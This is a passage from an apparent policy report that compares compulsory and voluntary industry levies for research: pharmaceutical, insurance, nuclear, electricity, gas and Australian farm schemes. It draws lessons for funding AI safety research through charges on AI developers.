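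AIFA issued calls again in 2016, 2017 and 2018, then none until 2023, and two in 2025. *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)* reports that AIFA had funded 282 studies in nine calls by 2018 (De Paola, Galliccia and colleagues, 2026). The programme had therefore funded 151 studies in its first three years and only 131 in the next eleven. Of the 282 studies, 111 concerned rare diseases or rare cancers and cost €43.5 million. When the second call of 2025 opened, AIFA's president, Robert Nisticò, said he had kept a promise by restarting the calls (AIFA, 2025). In a list of its procedures, AIFA (2026) describes the calls as periodic but impossible to schedule.

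The law still required companies to pay during these gaps, and AIFA sent its usual reminder of the 5 percent in 2017. Money that didn't go to research could stay in the fund or go to another permitted use, such as drug information. The 2025 call drew on part of the research money then on AIFA's books, but it doesn't state the total. Researchers who need to keep a team together are little better off if the money is still in the fund than if it is gone.

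The 2025 call on antibiotic resistance limits trials to 36 months from approval. This should produce quicker results, but it would exclude some of the research that the programme was created to fund. One early project was a trial of whether the drug mitotane keeps a rare cancer of the adrenal gland from returning after surgery. Its design required at least six years: four to find enough patients and two to follow them.

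### America's fee on health insurance

The United States makes insurers pay for a similar kind of research. The health reform law of 2010 created the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, or PCORI, an independent non-profit body that funds comparisons of treatments. Health insurers pay a flat annual fee for each person they cover, and so do employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly instead of buying insurance. The fee was $1 in the first year and $2 in the second, and has since risen with national health spending, reaching $3.47 for insurance years ending between October 2024 and September 2025.

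The fee on insurers brings in several hundred million dollars a year, and Congress adds money from the general budget. About a fifth of the combined fund goes to the federal health department, and PCORI gets the rest. The fee depends on how many people an insurer covers, which is much harder to manipulate than promotion spending in Italy, because an insurer knows that number and would have trouble hiding people. Charging insurers also makes sense because they all gain from knowing which treatments work, but each would prefer to free ride on trials that its rivals paid for.

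PCORI's funding was due to run out in 2019, and Congress renewed it that December for ten years. AIFA's levy never had such a deadline. An expiry date gives legislators a regular chance to review whether the research is worth the money, but it also gives opponents a regular chance to end the program and makes it risky to start a long trial near the deadline.

PCORI's critics have complained less about the fee than about the research it funded. Emanuel, Spiro and Huelskoetter (2016), in *Re-Evaluating the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute*, argued that PCORI had spent too little on direct comparisons of treatments, which were the main reason for creating it. Politics had also narrowed its task. The 2010 law forbids PCORI from using a limit on the cost of each additional year of healthy life to decide which treatments to recommend, which makes it harder to turn its research into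 decisions about prices. Insurers, employers, and drug and device makers all have seats on its board.

PCORI has nonetheless funded some trials that would have suited the Italian programme well. *Comparative Effectiveness of Aspirin Dosing in Cardiovascular Disease* (Jones et al., 2021) compared a low and a high daily dose of aspirin in 15,076 people with heart disease. It found no significant difference in deaths, heart attacks and strokes, though many patients on the high dose switched to the low one, which weakens the comparison. No manufacturer had much to gain from the answer. The trial began enrolling patients in 2016 and took about five years to report, so American funding doesn't seem to have made this kind of research much faster.

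### When the payers negotiate

Since 1992, drug companies have also paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their applications to sell new drugs. In the 2025 financial year, the fee was about $4.3 million for an application with clinical data. These fees pay for reviewers rather than a research programme. In return, the agency promises to meet deadlines, so companies get faster decisions.

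These fees are a useful precedent because the companies help decide the terms. The law behind the fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over what the fees will pay for and how quickly the agency will work, then sends the agreement to Congress. Fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs, so if the law lapsed, the agency would lose a large part of its staff. Congress has renewed the law every time. The current agreement runs until September 2027.

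For the first ten years, the agreements let the FDA use the fees to build up its reviews of drugs before approval, but not to watch for harm afterwards. Companies wanted quick reviews, and had no similar reason to want the agency to look harder for side effects in drugs they were already selling. Congress relaxed the restriction in 2002 and removed it in 2007, when it also required the agency to consult patient and consumer groups about each renewal of the agreement.

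The deadlines may have affected safety more directly. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to need a serious new warning or to leave the market for safety reasons. Reviewers may have rushed these decisions to meet the deadline. FDA staff disputed the data, and the correlation alone can't prove that rushing caused the problems.

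The fees also sped up drug approvals, which can save lives too. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even when they attributed all the harm from drugs that were later withdrawn to the fees, they estimated a loss of about 56,000 years. These estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how much each drug helped, but they make it hard to argue that industry funding simply made the FDA a worse regulator.

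The FDA's fees also have a safeguard that the Italian levy lacks. The agency can collect them only if Congress keeps the agency's public funding above a minimum, which makes it harder for legislators to use the fees as a reason to cut that funding.

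## What happened when nuclear operators had to pay?

Finland introduced a levy on nuclear operators in 2004, partly so that the government could withdraw its own funding. The safeguard on the FDA's fees is meant to prevent that kind of withdrawal. The Finnish levy raised about €7.84 million for safety research in 2023, according to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment (2024), and researchers received roughly the same amount that year. The United States charged its operators far more, about $750 million a year by the 2000s, to pay for finding a site and building a repository to bury their used fuel. The fund now holds around $50 billion, but the country still has no repository.

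### Why Finland stopped relying on goodwill

Before 2004, Finland's power companies, nuclear regulator, research institutes and industry ministry jointly funded national safety programmes on a voluntary basis. This arrangement had weakened for two reasons, according to *Hallituksen esitys Eduskunnalle laiksi ydinenergialain muuttamisesta*, the Finnish Government's 2003 bill that created the levy. The companies were cutting costs and losing interest in long-term research because Finland had opened its electricity market to competition in 1995. The ministry also kept reducing its contribution because it preferred to support newer industries. The other funders never knew how much it would give, which delayed their decisions and left researchers uncertain about their projects.

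Some of the organisations the government consulted suggested a voluntary agreement instead. The government rejected this because it didn't think an agreement could guarantee steady funding over many years.

The research was meant to keep experts available. Every year, new kinds of problems appear at nuclear plants somewhere in the world, because equipment ages or an accident reveals an unforeseen risk. The Finnish regulator, STUK, then has to decide whether Finland's reactors have the same problem. If it can't tell, it may have to shut them down for months as a precaution. Training a reactor physicist takes years, so Finland has to start before a problem appears, and foreign experts are harder to get at short notice.

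The levy also pays for research on nuclear waste. Finland had already chosen to bury its used fuel in the bedrock at Olkiluoto. The government thought it unreasonable to make the companies study alternatives to a plan it had approved, and expected people to trust such studies more if the authorities arranged them. But it wanted the companies to pay, because they produce the waste.

At first, the levy was meant to add almost no research. The national programmes had a budget of €5.4 million in 2003, and the government chose rates that would keep it about the same. It expected the levy to raise €3.7 million in 2004 but to cost operators only about €1.5 million extra, because they would no longer have to fund the regulator's share of the research and would probably cut their voluntary contributions. About 60 percent of the levy would therefore replace money the companies were already paying,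 and most of the rest would replace the ministry's €1.3 million.

The levy appears not to have increased research funding, but it may have prevented a much larger fall, since voluntary funding was already declining. Nobody can say how far funding would have fallen without it, because the government acted before the situation became critical.

### How the fee works

Finland has five working reactors. Teollisuuden Voima, or TVO, owns three and Fortum owns two. Each company pays two charges into the State Nuclear Waste Management Fund. The first depends on how many megawatts of heat its reactors can produce, which is roughly three times their electrical output. The second is a percentage of its waste liability, the estimated cost of disposing of the waste it has produced so far and dismantling its plants. The state research institute VTT also pays the second charge, because it has a closed research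 reactor to clean up.

The rates have changed several times:

| Period | Yearly charge per megawatt of heat | Yearly charge on waste liability |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | €220 | 0.08% |
| 2016–2020 | €570 | 0.13% |
| 2021–2025 | €390 | 0.10% |
| New Act | €240, plus €480 up to a maximum of €270,000 per company | 0.07% |

TVO's newest reactor, Olkiluoto 3, can produce 4,300 megawatts of heat. The first charge on it came to €2.45 million a year at the 2016–2020 rate and €1.68 million at the next rate.

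The higher rates were temporary. The amendment to the old Nuclear Energy Act that set them also let the fund pay for laboratories and equipment (Finlex). VTT's *Finnish nuclear safety research is renewed* credits the research programmes with helping to develop VTT's nuclear safety centre and a laboratory at LUT University that studies how water and steam behave in reactors. A temporary increase makes sense because laboratories need a lot of money for a few years and much less afterwards.

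A charge on capacity is much harder to avoid than Italy's charge on promotion. An operator can't disguise a reactor or reclassify part of its heat output, and it owes the same amount whether or not the plant runs. Under the old Act, companies had to start paying once the government approved a new reactor in principle. TVO therefore became liable for Olkiluoto 3 in 2004, although the reactor didn't begin regular production until 2023. Charging early gave the regulator time to learn about the reactor before having to approve it.

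Like a levy on sales, though, a charge on capacity gives companies no reason to be more careful.

Finland is replacing the 1987 Act. The government sent a new one to parliament on 12 March 2026, as World Nuclear News' *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation* reported. The Finnish parliament's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp* (2026) contains the version it adopted. For the five existing reactors and a waste liability of about €2.8 billion, the 2021–2025 rates would raise roughly €7.6 million a year, and the new rates about €5.5 million. Unless companies build more reactors, the reform will reduce the levy by more than a quarter.

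Under the new Act, a plant that uses technology not in general use in Finland pays €480 per megawatt instead of €240, and its waste charge also doubles. A separate charge, also €480 per megawatt, has a maximum that mostly helps large companies. A company with a single 100-megawatt reactor of an unfamiliar type would pay €960 per megawatt before the waste charge, while TVO would pay about €269. This seems harsh on small companies, but a regulator may need nearly as much expertise to understand a small new reactor as a large one.

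### Who decides what to study

In 2023, Finland merged its research programmes on reactor safety (SAFIR) and nuclear waste (KYT) into a six-year programme, SAFER2028. According to VTT's *New national research programme supports safe use of nuclear energy in Finland* (2022), the programme's budget is more than €10 million a year, including the research organisations' own contributions, and more than 150 researchers were expected to take part.

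Under the old Act, researchers apply for money in an open call. The ministry asks STUK for its opinion and proposes how to divide the money, and the fund's board decides. Projects must be of high scientific quality and produce publishable results. They can't directly support a licence application or an inspection, so an operator that needs a study to get its licence has to pay for it separately.

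STUK also has a large influence on the programme. Its deputy director was named to chair SAFER2028's management group, and its staff chaired the groups that ran SAFIR and KYT. The power companies have also had seats on these groups, along with the ministry and the main research organisations, so they can argue for research they would find useful, but they don't chair the groups.

VTT's position is more awkward, because it administers the programme, employs many of the researchers who apply to it and pays part of the levy. The Italian rules on conflicts of interest would be hard to apply in Finland, because the country has so few nuclear experts and many of them work at VTT.

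The fund's own board also looks after the €2.8 billion that the operators have set aside for waste disposal, so its members need to understand investment. Under the new Act, the government appoints up to seven members for three-year terms, including one proposed by the economy ministry and one by the finance ministry. No seats are reserved for operators.

Operators will nonetheless gain a formal say, because the fund will have to consult licence holders as well as the ministry and STUK before making grants. The new chapter on grants also drops the requirement that results be publishable, and gives priority to research that many people can use. These changes may not matter much while STUK leads the programme, but they remove some of the protection against capture.

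Both Acts contain an unusual safeguard for the companies, which requires the fund to return money to them in proportion to their payments if there aren't enough worthwhile projects. The new Act also requires it to return grant money that researchers don't use, which the old Act let it spend the following year. The fund therefore can't build up a large surplus, and the companies have a reason to check that it isn't wasting money. This would be a bad rule for a field with few researchers, because the fund would have to return money when it should be saving to train more of them.

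### What the 2022 evaluation found

In 2022, the ministry asked six experts from Finland, France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States to evaluate SAFIR and KYT. They interviewed the regulator and the companies, attended the researchers' presentations and reviewed spending and publications. They asked each project team the same questions, such as how much the research mattered for safety, how mature it was and how many months of work it had taken.

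*SAFIR2022 Program, KYT2022 Program and SAFER2028 Draft Framework External Evaluation Report* (Dubois, Ek and colleagues, 2022) concluded that users valued the programmes mainly as a source of new experts for regulating nuclear power and waste, which is what the government had asked for in 2003. A project can therefore be worthwhile even if its findings are uninteresting, because it teaches someone how to analyse a reactor.

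The evaluators were impressed by how much research the programmes produced with modest funding. One project built a model that links a nuclear plant to the electricity grid, which helps the regulator and grid operators see how a fault in one could affect the other. Another worked on predicting extreme weather and sea levels near the plants. Its researchers met informally with the regulator and power companies to discuss what they needed, and the evaluators thought these meetings were more useful than the programme's official ones.

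They were less impressed by some research in mature fields, which they thought might add little to knowledge or safety, though they still saw some value in it as training. This defence is reasonable, but it could apply to almost any project, and students would presumably learn at least as much from working on a more important question.

The evaluators also called funding for human and organisational factors "critically low". This research covers, for example, how control-room crews handle unexpected events and how a company can improve its safety culture. Only four of SAFIR's 40 projects were in the group that covered it. In 2019 and 2020, about half of the money went to studying ageing and the barriers that contain radiation, and to checking the tools used to analyse reactors. Research on ageing may help operators run old plants for longer, but the regulator also needs it to decide whether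 to let them.

Part of the problem may be that existing projects have an advantage. About 30 percent of the levy money went to projects with guaranteed funding for several years. The others had to reapply every year, although most succeeded. Researchers proposed few new one- or two-year projects, because applications for them took a lot of work and rarely succeeded. Small projects also spent a disproportionate share of their money on administration. Dubois and colleagues recommended less paperwork and suggested giving guaranteed projects a larger share of the money, but the larger share could leave even less for new ideas.

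The programme is fairly cheap to run. Its administration cost about €570,000 in 2023, or 7 percent of the amount granted for research.

The evaluation has the usual weakness of relying on people who benefit from the programme. The regulator gets experts without having to train them all itself, and the researchers get paid. The evaluation team could count papers and doctoral theses (SAFIR produced four in 2019 and seven in 2020), but it couldn't measure how much safer the reactors had become. Serious accidents are so rare that a country with five reactors could go decades without one even if all the research were useless.

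### America's waste fund

From April 1983, American nuclear operators paid the federal government a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of electricity they generated and sold. A large reactor that sold 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year owed $8 million, about as much as Finland's research levy raises. In return, the government promised to begin taking the operators' used fuel by the end of January 1998. The money was meant to cover all the disposal work, including searching for a site, studying the rock, and building and running the repository.

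The fees went into the Nuclear Waste Fund, but the Department of Energy couldn't spend them until Congress approved an amount each year. Budget rules from 1985 and 1990 made it much harder for Congress to approve spending. The fees automatically counted as income that reduced the federal deficit, while spending from the fund counted towards a limit that it shared with unrelated programmes. Suppose the operators paid $750 million in a year and Congress approved $400 million for the repository. The other $350 million would make the deficit look smaller, and Congress could spend it on the repository only by cutting something else or raising the limit.

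In 2012, a commission set up by the Obama administration reported that these rules and other decisions had made most of the money effectively inaccessible to the waste programme. By then the fund held about $27 billion in Treasury bonds, so the government had already spent the cash on other things and would have to tax or borrow to repay it.

Besides the budget rules, the repository faced political opposition. The department had planned to study three sites in detail, but in 1987 Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada objected for decades. Congress overrode the state's veto in 2002, and the department applied for a licence in 2008. The Obama administration then decided to abandon the site and tried to withdraw the application in 2010. Harry Reid of Nevada, the Senate majority leader, also opposed the project. Congress provided no new money for it after 2011.

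The fees did produce knowledge. The government spent roughly $15 billion on the search for a repository. Most of it came from the fund, and taxpayers contributed the rest to cover military waste. Finland's research fund would take well over a thousand years to spend that much at its current rate. Scientists dug a tunnel several miles long into Yucca Mountain and studied how water might carry radioactive material through the rock. In 2015, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff completed a review that found the design met most of the safety requirements, though the department still lacked the necessary rights to land and water. Much of this research is specific to Yucca Mountain, so it is much less useful if nobody puts waste there.

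Operators kept paying after the project stopped. Several of them, along with the state officials who regulate electricity prices, asked a federal court to end the fee. The Department of Energy argued that it couldn't tell whether the fee was too high, because it didn't know what would replace Yucca Mountain. Its estimates of the fund's eventual balance ranged from a shortfall of $2 trillion to a surplus of $4.9 trillion.

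In November 2013, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this range was useless for deciding whether the fee was adequate. The law required the department to compare the fee with the cost of disposal, even if the department said that the cost was unknowable. The judges ordered the energy secretary to ask Congress to set the fee at zero until the government returned to the plan in the law or Congress adopted another. Congress didn't block the change, and operators stopped paying in May 2014.

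Interest has since increased the fund to around $50 billion. Taxpayers have also paid operators more than $10 billion in damages because the government failed to collect their fuel on time, a delay the fund was meant to prevent.

### Why only one fund got stuck

The most important difference is probably who could block the spending. Finland's fund is outside the state budget, and its board can make grants without annual approval from parliament. The fund gains nothing by withholding money, since it has to refund what it doesn't spend. In the United States, Congress had to approve the spending every year and had a financial reason not to. Operators had no right to a refund.

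Finland's work was also easier to divide. If one of SAFIR's 40 projects failed, the others could continue, and the regulator would still have some of the experts it needed. The American fund depended on one site in Nevada, which didn't want it. More spending might have sped up the project but wouldn't have made the state agree.

The comparison is a little unfair to the United States, because the two funds had different purposes. Most of the American money was meant for construction, and a fund that has to pay for decades of disposal should build up a large balance first. The Finnish counterpart to the American fund is the €2.8 billion that TVO, Fortum and VTT have set aside for waste, which is also held in loans and investments. TVO and Fortum paid for the main studies of the Olkiluoto site through Posiva, a company they own together, rather than through Finland's research levy.

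Finland separated three tasks that the American fund combined. The companies investigate the site and build the repository, one fund holds savings in case they fail to finish the job, and another pays for independent expertise. So a dispute over the repository needn't stop the research that helps the regulator judge it. The United States has a similar arrangement for reactor safety, where operators' fees to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cover much of its research.

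Finland's scheme is also easier to run because it is small. Two power companies pay almost all of the levy, which has little effect on electricity prices, and they get trained experts they can hire. American operators were paying nearly a hundred times as much for a service they never received, so they had far more reason to sue.

Even a small American levy on AI developers could have the same budget problem. Congress could avoid that problem by letting the research body spend the money without a yearly vote, as it did with the insurance fees that support PCORI.

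## Can the threat of a levy do the work of a levy?

American electric utilities kept control of their research money by setting up their own institute before Congress could tax them. In 1971 two senators proposed a charge on every kilowatt-hour to pay for a federal research agency. The utilities asked for a year to develop an alternative, and founded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). By 1978 its budget was more than $220 million a year, and it kept growing for over a decade. Then competition came to the electricity market, and members cut their contributions by nearly 30 percent in two years.

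### A year to build an alternative

For most of the industry's history, electric utilities left research to the companies that sold them equipment, such as General Electric and Westinghouse. *Managing Electrotechnology Innovation in the USA* (Lee and Loftness, 1987) attributes this partly to how states regulated electricity prices. A utility that did its own research had to defend the cost to state regulators before charging customers for it, but it had less to explain when a manufacturer did the research and included the cost in the price of a turbine.

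This arrangement worked less well once utilities began connecting their systems, because no manufacturer was responsible for the whole grid. In 1963 Joseph Swidler, chairman of the Federal Power Commission, urged the utilities to organise research together. After two years of prodding they formed the Electric Research Council, which had almost no staff and spent $7 million to $10 million a year.

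In November 1965 a relay opened at Niagara Falls and overloaded other lines, and much of the north-eastern United States lost power for 12 hours. Congress held hearings and found that nobody had overall responsibility for how the connected systems performed. In 1971 Senators Warren Magnuson and Ernest Hollings responded with a bill that would put a small tax on each kilowatt-hour into a trust fund and create a federal agency to spend it on research.

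The utilities had meanwhile been working out how much research they needed. Their plan, known as the Green Book, put the cost at more than $30 billion by 2000, including whatever the government contributed. That was about $1 billion a year, at least a hundred times what the Electric Research Council was spending.

Shearon Harris, who ran a utility in North Carolina and led the industry's main trade association, took the plan to the national association of state utility regulators. Its members decided what utilities could charge, so they could ensure that the research cost shareholders little. In late 1971 the regulators' association passed a resolution endorsing the programme and preparing the way for utilities to recover the cost from customers.

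In March 1972 Harris and Charles Luce, the head of New York's Consolidated Edison, asked Magnuson's committee to hold the bill for a year. Harris promised to return to support it if the utilities failed. He then spoke to chief executives around the country, many of whom asked how soon a million dollars would buy something their customers could see. According to *Perceptions of EPRI* (1978), published in the institute's own magazine, *EPRI Journal*, he told them that they could manage the research themselves if they organised it within the year.

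The utilities incorporated EPRI in April 1972 and hired Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and university dean, to run it from January 1973. They initially committed $60 million. When Starr testified to the Senate that February he was the only employee, but by the end of the year he had a staff of about 100. By the start of 1978 EPRI employed nearly 420 people and supported more than 900 projects.

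EPRI (1981) counted 650 sponsors, which owned about 70 percent of the country's generating capacity, and planned to spend $270 million in 1982. Harris had counted about 4,100 companies, cooperatives and public utilities, so only about one in six was a sponsor, presumably including most of the large ones. The others could free ride, since EPRI gave its technical information to anyone who asked. They would have had to pay a tax on each kilowatt-hour. Membership later peaked at about 90 percent of capacity, according to the National Academies' *Prioritization and Decision Making in Technology Development*.

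### Why the utilities took the threat seriously

The senators had already drafted their bill, and Magnuson chaired the committee that would consider it. The one-year delay gave Harris a deadline to use on reluctant executives. The Green Book also gave everyone a sum to argue about, and because it was the industry's own estimate, the utilities could hardly offer another $10 million a year and claim to have dealt with the problem.

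The utilities could also expect the threat to go away if they did what the senators wanted. Magnuson had signalled that he cared more about getting the research done than about creating another agency, according to EPRI Journal's *EPRI's 20th Anniversary* (1993). If he had wanted the agency for its own sake, they would have had much less reason to build an alternative.

It is harder to say how much the threat contributed. The regulators' resolution removed one of the utilities' old reasons for leaving research to manufacturers, and that alone might have led some companies to join. Robert Bell of Consolidated Edison, who worked on the Green Book, called the bill the stick, but he also thought utilities wanted a laboratory like the telephone company's Bell Labs. Utilities could also pool money without being threatened. In 1971 they were raising about $300 million among themselves for their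 share of an experimental nuclear reactor, though that was a single project with the government as a partner.

Most of this history comes from EPRI and its founders, who may have exaggerated how close the industry came to federal control because it makes a good founding story. Still, the Electric Research Council had never spent more than about $10 million a year, despite the blackout and years of persuasion, and EPRI had $60 million within a year of the Senate hearing. The threat probably made a large difference, especially to how quickly the utilities acted.

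It hardly mattered whether the bill would have passed if the utilities had ignored it. An executive only had to think that a federal tax was fairly likely and worse than paying dues, and the dues cost a utility little once regulators had agreed that customers would cover them.

AI developers face much less pressure to fund safety research, because none of the leading proposals to tax them would set aside money for it.

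### What the utilities got by keeping control

EPRI's board set the members' dues and the total budget. A utility's dues depended on its number of customers, generating capacity and revenue. About 450 people from the industry sat on the committees that reviewed the research.

Starr had expected to run a few large, long-term projects. But members kept bringing him problems they needed to solve sooner. For example, they had spent $400 million on scrubbers, which remove sulphur from a power plant's exhaust, and were having a lot of trouble with them. Owners of one type of nuclear reactor also asked for help. EPRI took on the questions many companies shared and left them to handle repairs to particular designs themselves. By 1981 it acknowledged a major shift in its work from long-term research to nearer-term problems.

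This was a reasonable use of the members' money, but their influence was less reassuring on questions such as acid rain. EPRI ran a large programme on acid rain while its members owned many of the coal plants that caused it.

Some critics doubted that the utilities meant to do much research at all. Starr recalled that Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, turned up before the February 1973 hearing and told reporters that EPRI was a sham to hold off the federal agency. Nader predicted that utilities would never support it, and he was wrong about that. Others saw EPRI as a "docile showpiece" for a reluctant industry. One senator asked whether utilities would simply study things that used more electricity, such as electric cars. (Richard Balzhiser, the White House official who had to answer, later became EPRI's president. He thought electric cars would be in the public interest.)

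Critics also thought Starr was too fond of nuclear power. He had proposed spending as much on coal as on nuclear, and each received about a quarter of the operating budget.

EPRI tried to reassure its critics with an advisory council of 25 people from outside its industry committees, including seven state utility regulators. The council could comment on whether the programme served the public, but the board made the decisions. The regulators probably had more influence in their own states, where they could refuse to let a utility charge its customers for its EPRI dues.

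A federal agency might have been more willing to study questions that embarrassed the utilities, but it might also have had to wait for Congress to release its money every year, as the nuclear waste programme did.

### The surcharge on gas

Gas companies financed their shared research with something much closer to a levy. They formed the Gas Research Institute (GRI) in 1976, during a national gas shortage, when federal regulators were urging the industry to do more research. From 1978 to 1992, the interstate pipelines that were members of GRI added the same small surcharge to each unit of gas they carried. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) capped pipelines' rates but let them add the surcharge on top of the cap, so customers paid for the research.

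In return, GRI applied to FERC for approval each year with a budget and a five-year plan, and FERC had to decide whether the programme was worth charging for. In 1981 a federal appeals court allowed FERC to approve research on furnaces and water heaters, because using less gas would help keep prices down. In 1989 the same court ruled that FERC hadn't properly considered whether such projects were reasonably likely to benefit customers soon enough. It told FERC to ask whether successful research would help the kinds of customers who were paying for it.

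This is a sensible protection for gas customers, but applied strictly, it would rule out research that mainly protects people who don't buy gas. FERC nonetheless continued to consider environmental and safety research worth charging for.

The surcharge began to fail when pipelines had to compete. For example, a pipeline might be allowed to charge up to 50 cents for carrying a unit of gas, plus 2 cents for GRI, but a factory that could burn oil instead might refuse to pay more than 45 cents in total. The pipeline would accept this but still owe GRI 2 cents of it, because each member had to pay a fixed share of GRI's yearly costs whether or not it collected the money from customers. By 1992 two pipelines had resigned from GRI, complaining that their shareholders were paying for the research.

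The following year FERC approved a settlement that let pipelines take any discount out of the surcharge first and pass on to GRI only what they collected. In the example, GRI would get nothing from the factory. A local gas company with only one pipeline to buy from would get no discount and would still pay the full 2 cents. FERC accepted that this moved some of the cost onto these captive customers, and the appeals court allowed it in 1994 as a reasonable way to keep GRI operating.

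Pipeline companies still wanted to leave GRI. FERC's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997) proposed making part of the surcharge compulsory for every interstate pipeline, whether or not it belonged to GRI, and forbidding discounts on that part. The money would pay for research with widely shared benefits, such as safety and environmental research. GRI had identified about $90 million of such projects for 1997. William Hogan, a professor on GRI's board, had warned FERC that free riding would make voluntary funding collapse. FERC agreed that there was little evidence the industry would voluntarily pay for enough research.

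A year later FERC approved a plan to make all of the funding voluntary. Opposition to its proposal had forced the parties to negotiate, and in 1998 they agreed to phase out the surcharge by the end of 2004. Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998) gives the yearly amounts:

| Year | Industry funding for GRI |
|---|---|
| 1998 | $164 million |
| 1999 | $132 million |
| 2000 | $98 million |
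| 2001 | up to $70 million |
| 2002–2004 | up to $60 million a year |

Pipeline companies, gas producers and consumer representatives supported the agreement. Some local gas companies on the East Coast objected because customers in other regions would get discounts on the surcharge and theirs wouldn't.

GRI's successor, the Gas Technology Institute, tried to bring the surcharge back in 2004. It asked for 0.56 cents per dekatherm (roughly a thousand cubic feet of gas) to raise $48 million a year. A household using 80 dekatherms a year would have paid about 45 cents. The institute argued that it was a separate organisation from GRI and that the 1998 agreement didn't bind it. FERC rejected the request in its *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004).

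The opponents included factories and fertiliser makers, which had a lot to pay because they use a lot of gas. The state officials who represent household consumers also objected, even though supporters had always said that consumers would benefit most. The institute has had to make its case state by state. *Direct Testimony of Ronald Edelstein*, submitted to regulators in Missouri, describes the benefits of the institute's research. Edelstein had already filed testimony in six other states.

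### When electricity customers could leave

EPRI faced a similar problem a few years after GRI. A 1992 law encouraged competition in the wholesale power market, and in 1996 FERC required utilities to let other producers use their transmission lines. Many states also began planning to let customers choose their supplier. A utility that paid EPRI's dues could then lose business to one that didn't.

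The GAO, Congress's auditor, measured the effect in *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998). Adjusted for inflation, members' contributions to EPRI fell from $424 million in 1994 to $300 million in 1996. Of the 80 utilities the GAO contacted, 12 left EPRI in those years, and most of the others paid less. Utilities' total research spending fell by about a third between 1993 and 1996, from $708 million to $476 million.

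The utilities' research managers told the auditors that they were cutting costs to prepare for competition. A utility with a monopoly lost nothing when a distant company used the same discovery, but now that company might be a rival, so managers also moved money from shared, long-term projects to private ones that would pay off quickly.

Competition wasn't the only reason that energy research declined. PNNL, a federal laboratory, also blamed lower energy prices for the fall in private research. The Department of Energy, which had no competitors, cut its own electricity research by about 30 percent between 1995 and 1998 because Congress was trying to reduce spending. But competition was probably the main cause for the utilities, given their managers' own explanation and preference for research that rivals couldn't use.

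The original threat had also disappeared. Congress was cutting its own energy research and was unlikely to take over the utilities' programme, so a company could leave EPRI without much fear of bringing back the tax.

EPRI survived by letting members choose what to buy. Under its old system, a utility paid its dues and got all the results. By 1997 EPRI offered a menu of projects, and only the companies that paid for a project could see its results. This stopped free riding by making the research private. Only about a tenth of the members still supported most of the programme. EPRI's managers recognised that few companies would choose long or risky projects, so they reserved about 12 percent of the budget for such projects.

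Letting members choose which projects to fund did have one clear advantage. In the 1980s, EPRI had worried that in some areas only about 10 percent of its results came into wide use within three to five years. The National Academies found that requiring members to commit money to each project had largely solved this. But this would be a poor way to fund AI safety research that mainly protects the public, because the public wouldn't be choosing the projects.

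EPRI and GRI both depended on customers who couldn't switch suppliers. A monopoly utility could add its dues to its customers' bills without losing business, and a pipeline could do the same to a town with no other supplier. So although utilities joined EPRI voluntarily, their customers had little more choice about paying than they would have had under the senators' tax.

AI developers don't have protected territories. If one developer pledged 2 percent of its revenue to safety research and its rivals didn't, it would have to accept lower profits or risk losing customers by raising prices. Its pledge would be under pressure from the start, as EPRI's dues were in the 1990s.

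A compulsory charge on every seller would remove most of this disadvantage. Some utility managers and EPRI officials suggested a charge on all electricity entering the grid for the same reason, and many managers thought it would be fairer than letting some companies pay nothing. Customers could still switch to something the charge didn't cover, as gas users could switch to oil. In AI, a company might switch to a free model that it runs on its own computers.

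## What happens when an industry votes to tax itself?

Australian farmers have avoided the problem that weakened EPRI. Once most producers of a crop or animal agree to a levy, the government collects it from all of them, so nobody can stop paying because a rival did. The government also adds its own money. The present system dates from 1989. Farmers seem to like it, but it is hard to show how much research it has added.

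### How the farm levies work

An industry group usually starts the process by proposing what a levy would fund, who would pay it and how much. It also consults the producers who would have to pay. A majority of them must agree to a new levy or a change to an existing one, according to the Department of Agriculture's *New levies legislation makes obligations clearer* (2024). If the minister accepts the proposal, parliament makes it law. The law restricts the money to the purposes the industry chose, which can include marketing, biosecurity and testing food for residues as well as research.

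Producers who want to abolish a levy presumably need a majority too, so an unpopular levy could continue for years because nobody has organised a campaign against it. This is a good argument for regular ballots.

Most farmers don't pay the levy to the government directly, because a selling agent, processor or exporter pays it on their behalf. Someone who sells 200 grass-fed cattle owes A$5 for each, or A$1,000 in total, which is 0.25 percent of the price if the animals fetch A$2,000 each. A flat charge loses value through inflation, and in October 2026 a review committee recommended raising it to A$6 by July 2028, as the journalist James Nason (2026) reported in *Cattle levy review recommends $1/head increase by 2028*. The proposal was due to go to levy payers that November.

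The research money goes to 15 research and development corporations, of which five are public bodies and ten are companies owned by their industries. According to the Department of Agriculture's *About the levy system*, the government pays half of a corporation's eligible research spending, up to a cap of 0.5 percent of the industry's average yearly output over three years. For an industry that produces A$2 billion a year, the cap is A$10 million. If its corporation spends A$16 million on eligible research, growers and the government pay A$8 million each. If it spends A$30 million, the government pays A$10 million and growers pay the other A$20 million.

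In 2023–24 producers paid just over A$600 million in levies for all purposes, and the government added A$470 million for research. The corporations' total funding that year was A$1.47 billion, including grants and other income, according to the trade publication AFDJ. For comparison, ABARES's *Agricultural research and development (R&D) investment in Australia* puts all funding for farm research at A$3.0 billion in 2024–25. (ABARES is the agriculture department's own economics bureau.)

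The Department of Agriculture justifies its contribution by pointing out that most rural industries consist of many small producers who may not be able to afford research individually. This is a good argument for a compulsory levy but a weaker one for public money, because the levy already lets small producers pay for research together.

### Public money in place of private money

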